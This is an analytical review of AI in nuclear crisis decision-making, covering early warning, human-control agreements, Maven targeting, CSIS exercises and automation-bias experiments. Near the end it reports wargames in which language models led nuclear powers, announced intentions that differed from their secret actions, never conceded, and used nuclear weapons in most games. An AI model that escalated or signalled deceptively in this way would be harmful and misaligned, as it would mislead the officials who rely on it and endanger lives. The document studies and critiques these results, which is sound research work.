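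Automating retaliation could also relieve pressure on leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly developed a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the military leadership did not respond. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Former Soviet officers told interviewers that its purpose was to let leaders wait when a warning was ambiguous, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Such automation might therefore have given leaders more time to decide, while leaving fewer safeguards if the sensors were wrong.

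Horowitz and colleagues left open whether automation would do more harm than good. In 2026 Horowitz suggested that the answer might change as a technology matures. At first people trust it too much. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience teaches them how well it performs. On this view, Hersman's true believers and skeptics could be the same officials at different times. Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt may be useful in detecting missile attacks because it protects against automation bias. Experience is also harder to gain there than in most fields, since governments hope never to see a real attack.

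### Human control and the debate over NC3

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had already made similar commitments with the United States. The agreement matters because it rejects a machine that could start a nuclear war alone, and because China and the United States rarely agree on nuclear weapons. It does not cover the information a human would base that decision on.

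Horowitz shows this limit in discussing a possible agreement on human control. A state could keep a human in charge of launch while using AI to recognise patterns in its early-warning system or to watch another state's nuclear forces. Petrov decided what to report, and a less sceptical officer could have passed on the false alarm without breaking such an agreement. Horowitz and colleagues give a deadly example from the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted the system's incorrect identification.

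American policy goes somewhat further than the Biden-Xi statement. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the Pentagon promised to keep people involved in every step essential to advising a president on nuclear use or carrying out the president's decision. That covers warning and advice as well as launch. But an official who forwards a program's findings without checking them would count as involved. A stronger agreement might require an independent human assessment of every AI warning, but rivals would struggle to verify it, and in a short crisis the assessment might use up the time the software had saved.

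Some people expect AI in NC3 to bring a net benefit. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to preserve its deterrent. They would deal with shrinking decision time by automating more of the response. Others cited in the paper have a more modest hope that AI will make early warning more accurate by processing large amounts of data quickly. Pessimists reply that automated systems have failed before, and that developers have no data from real nuclear wars to train them on.

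A false alarm is most dangerous in an automated response system, because no one like Petrov could question the alarm before launch. Human error is dangerous too, and Horowitz argues that software could prevent some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained operators make. Militaries also have good reason to test the systems they buy, since one with large safety flaws does not work well.

Horowitz and colleagues describe software that could reroute messages around damaged communications links, and unmanned aircraft that could relay signals if an enemy disabled satellites. Engineers can test these uses repeatedly in peacetime by jamming a link and checking whether the message arrives, but they cannot test in the same way whether a program can detect a rival's decision to start a nuclear war. The case for a net benefit is therefore strongest in communications and weakest in judging a rival's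 intentions, which is where Hersman and her co-authors expect leaders to need the most help.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 provides an example of AI-supported speed in conventional warfare. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the Maven system, now a Palantir product that helps commanders find and select targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of at least one every 90 seconds, although many teams work at once and planners may have studied some targets for years.

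One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported that Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

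Each suggested cause would support a different part of Hersman's argument. Outdated intelligence would be a data failure that faster software could pass on without correcting. Too much reliance on AI would fit her account of true believers. Ignored warnings could result from overload, but also from ordinary negligence. Until investigators establish what happened, it is unclear whether AI caused the error at Minab, although having a human make the final decision did not prevent it.

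The comparison with a nuclear crisis is also limited. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American commanders did not have to fear that a mistaken strike would look like an attack on a nuclear arsenal, and Iranian leaders had no arsenal to use before losing it. The United States had chosen to go to war and largely set the pace of its own attacks. In the crises that concern Hersman, leaders would interpret an enemy's actions under threat of nuclear attack, and neither side would fully control the pace.

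## What crisis exercises and experiments show

Crises between nuclear powers are rare, and governments seldom publish how their leaders weighed new technology during one, so researchers simulate them. In 2019, Hersman's Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS ran eight tabletop exercises with nearly 150 people, from students of nuclear policy to former senior officials. Hersman and colleagues used the exercises to examine how Americans would decide which surveillance tools to use against a nuclear-armed rival.

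### The CSIS tabletop exercises

Five sessions used a scenario set in the Taiwan Strait in 2024. After a close encounter between Chinese and Taiwanese ships, China demands that Taiwan's navy leave the strait and extends the zone in which it polices air traffic. American ships then report errors in satellite navigation, and several American satellites stop sending images. The other three began during fighting in Korea. North Korea has attacked a South Korean island, taken 50 marines hostage and seized a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea. The American president wants to restore the old border without a large conventional war or any nuclear use.

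In each session, a technology team playing the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon drew up a list of surveillance options and targets. A policy team playing the president's senior advisers questioned the technologists, voted on each option, and could attach conditions. The technologists could argue for an option but could not vote.

| Option | Approved, China scenario | Approved, North Korea scenario |
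|---|---|---|
| AI analysis software | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Hacking through undisclosed software flaws | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Unmanned underwater vehicles | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Unmanned surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Manned stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Compact sensors placed on the ground | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Policy teams approved AI analysis software eight times out of nine, the highest rate for any option. Their conditions were mostly about whether the software worked. They wanted operators to already have high confidence in it and to test it before a crisis. They would also share its results with allies, but not its methods. Their conditions for drones were about where the aircraft could fly.

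This suggests that the players worried more about AI's reliability than about its power to provoke. Analysis software can run at home on data the United States already holds, so a rival cannot see it or shoot it down. But the teams voted on the software separately, so their votes are weak evidence of how they would judge software combined with sensors and weapons, as in the search for Chinese missiles. The teams also chose what to collect but did not interpret the results, so the exercises did not test whether leaders would trust AI too much or too little.

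### Caution and missing information

The technologists were surprised by how cautious the policy teams were, and thought some of their decisions were irrational. Policy teams treated internationally recognised borders as firm limits even in the Korean scenario, where a war had begun. They approved drones at almost the same rate in both scenarios, always with limits on where the drones could go.

Part of this caution came from fear of provoking the enemy, as Hersman's argument implies. But the players also worried about their own side's reaction. If an enemy publicly shot down an American aircraft, the president might feel forced to respond, whereas the United States could more easily keep quiet about a lost underwater vehicle. After Iran shot down the American drone in June 2019, one group playing the China scenario decided to send manned aircraft into the disputed area before any drones.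 Hersman and her colleagues suspect the news influenced this choice.

Unexpectedly, fear of escalation could leave leaders without information they need. In the China scenario, policy teams approved fixed networks of underwater sensors at narrow sea passages all four times they considered them. They approved more intrusive underwater vehicles, which would have supplied far more useful information, only a third of the time. Teams also tended to reject spying on an enemy's command systems, even when they badly needed to know what the enemy's leaders were thinking, because they could not find a way to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones.

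Hersman and colleagues conclude that such gaps could contribute to surprise attacks, failed deterrence or miscalculation. This supports Hersman and Stadler's earlier warning that cautious leaders might "fly blind". It also makes the argument about provocation harder to turn into advice, since a government could cause escalation by collecting too little information as well as too much. However, the exercises showed only that players gave up information, not that a crisis got worse as a result.

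North Korea was a partial exception to the caution. Players set fewer limits on watching its nuclear command systems, and one said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to gather as much as possible about its nuclear forces. Yet Hersman and her co-authors expect a state with a small arsenal to be the most easily provoked. If real officials behaved like these players, they would be least careful where, according to the theory, the danger is greatest.

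Nobody played China or North Korea as an independent opponent, so the exercises measured how much Americans feared provoking a rival but could not show whether the rival would feel provoked. Hersman and her colleagues acknowledge that the players' respect for borders may reflect Western assumptions that an adversary does not share.

The exercises were not designed to produce replicable data, and the votes are a weak basis for statistics. Teams sometimes voted on several versions of one technology in a single session, so the 50 drone votes are not 50 independent judgements. The two scenarios differ in both the enemy and the stage of the crisis, so it is impossible to tell which of these changed a vote. Some figures in the text also conflict with the table. For the North Korea scenario, the text gives no approvals of manned aircraft, but the table lists one in three. The text also gives three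 approvals of fixed underwater networks in that scenario, while the table lists only one approval for underwater vehicles of any kind. The AI figures are consistent, but there were only nine votes, so one different decision would change the approval rate by 11 percentage points.

### Randomised games and autonomous weapons

In 2023 another CSIS group, the Futures Lab, ran games that came closer to a controlled experiment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which Hersman once led, helped pay for the study.

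The players led a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. Purple followed a script in which it first applied pressure, then struck the ally's bases, and finally used conventional weapons against targets that included Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

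CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their overall strategy, the parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack, or their estimates of nuclear risk. It presents this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But the games cannot settle that question, because the organisers varied what players knew about a rival's AI, not whether anyone had AI or used it to make decisions. The games also had just 29 players in two groups, so the usual tests would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is a very large effect in studies of behaviour.

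The only significant difference came after Purple's widespread attacks in the third round, when players who did not know about Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response than those who did. They hoped a forceful blow would make up for what they did not know and keep the war from escalating. This gives some support to Hersman's concern about secret capabilities, although one significant result among about six comparisons could be due to chance.

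The third round is also relevant to entanglement, because Purple attacked equipment that Green would need to detect a nuclear strike. Neither group responded with nuclear weapons, but the organisers had told the players that the attacks were conventional. In a real crisis, leaders might not know what was coming next, and Hersman's argument depends on that uncertainty.

Both groups also wanted more surveillance, even though they recognised that Purple's AI might misread it. The 2019 policy teams had also approved most drone flights once they could keep them outside enemy territory, so they may have been less cautious than they seem by comparison.

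*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes an earlier RAND wargame in which players used autonomous weapons in a conventional conflict. Players signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had, and the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is closer to Horowitz's argument about the speed of combat than to Hersman's about surveillance. The game shows one way that short decision times could cause unintended escalation, but a single conventional game cannot show how often this would happen or whether it would lead to nuclear war.

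RAND also found that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones. Some of the 2019 policy teams had likewise preferred manned aircraft because they showed more determination. The technologists disagreed because drones could collect nearly all the same information at less risk.

In a more recent game at Stanford's Hoover Institution, American policy specialists played Chinese military leaders. A player's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a system that could coordinate the defences of Chinese ships and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group insisted that a human give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel, but the organisers had scripted this, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' insistence on human control is more informative and resembles the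 caution of the 2019 teams, although real Chinese officers might choose differently.

### Trust in an algorithm's advice

Hersman's account of skeptics and true believers is easier to test because researchers can give many people the same task and change only the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

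Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as having completed extensive testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when the task was harder. This modest effect fits Hersman's concern that pressure makes people rely on technology.

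In this experiment, the people most ready to follow AI knew a little about it, which complicates the idea that unfamiliarity produces true believers. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct, and identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from advising a president.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment, which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Both percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including ones in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the estimated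 chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and skill at the task.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public barely responded to this. The 2019 policy teams had likewise made testing a condition of using AI.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, and conclude that training against excessive trust may not fix excessive doubt. This result is harder to interpret, since the cadets' figure probably includes trials in which they kept a correct answer because the algorithm agreed with it, which is not rejecting advice. The figure covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number of all easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519).

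The experiment also does not prove that military education caused the better results. The public sample dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets volunteered for the study. Mistakes of omission, such as missing a threat because the machine gave no alarm, would matter greatly in nuclear early warning, but the task could not reveal them.

Governments might also accept automation because it makes their threats more effective. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that, in an experiment with British members of parliament, an automated Russian nuclear threat was more effective than an ordinary explicit one, but not significantly more credible. The experiment tested deliberate threats, so it bears only indirectly on Hersman's argument about unintended escalation.

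### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games without human players. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

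Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because an accident escalated an already extreme nuclear move to that level.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is difficult to separate from that of the rest of the story. In one game, the model showed restraint for 18 turns and then, with defeat approaching, moved from conventional operations to a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. This is the closest any of these studies comes to Hersman's wormhole, but the escalation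 began during a conventional war rather than below the level of open fighting, and the model chose to use nuclear weapons before the accident happened. The deadline also marked the end of the game, which is different from having minutes to judge a warning.

Andrew Reddie, who co-wrote *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, and Ankit Panda object that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would make decisions in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because their training texts contain far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also finds that the results offer limited insight into real escalation.

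In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) propose that the rules of the game may matter more than the models' training. In their simulation, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side gained new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. They also let models describe their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a list, and they cannot say which difference mattered.

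These simulations are therefore poor evidence of how human leaders would behave, but they could matter if leaders ask such models for advice, because a model that tends to recommend escalation might influence an official who trusts it too much. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments should use open-ended wargames to look for failures in models that influence decisions, and should not base policy on games run with language models without an auditable case that this is safe. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a set of tests, developed with CSIS, of how leading models answer nuclear-policy questions.

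Testing models alone leaves out the interaction between people and AI that most concerns Hersman. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) calls for repeated wargames in which some human players have AI decision support and others do not. Such games could measure whether the software makes people decide faster, check less or escalate more. None of the games described here made that comparison.

### Training, familiarity and joint planning

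Besides training against bias, Hersman and colleagues recommend that officials become familiar with new surveillance tools through exercises and everyday use, because they expect leaders to reject or restrict tools they first encounter in a crisis. They also want joint planning by conventional and nuclear specialists to cover the early stages of a crisis.

The cadet experiment offers moderate support for training. Future officers who had studied AI and military decision-making trusted AI too much less often than similar civilians did, but they were not randomly assigned to that education. If reliance on AI peaks among people who know a little about it, as the larger survey suggests, an introductory briefing could lead skeptics to trust it too much. Training would need to cover the tool's failures and include practice in checking its output, and someone would need to test whether it worked.

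The 2019 exercises offer direct evidence that familiarity with a technology changes decisions about using it. Policy teams were at first doubtful about high-altitude aircraft and airships that could watch one area for long periods. After the technologists answered their questions, the teams approved these craft all three times in the China scenario and two out of three times in the North Korea scenario. More approvals don't necessarily mean better decisions, because familiarity could remove sensible fears as well as mistaken ones. The policy teams knew less about the technology, but the technologists paid little attention to how an enemy might interpret its use, so they need to learn from the policy teams too.

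The recommendation on joint planning has the least experimental support. The exercises revealed a divide between technologists and policymakers, but they did not compare mixed teams of conventional and nuclear planners with separate ones. The best evidence for the recommendation is that players could not work out how to spy on an enemy's conventional command systems without also appearing to threaten its nuclear ones. Planners from both fields could identify the systems that pose this problem in advance and agree which to leave alone. They could also give the enemy side its own players in an exercise, to begin testing whether an enemy would notice that restraint.
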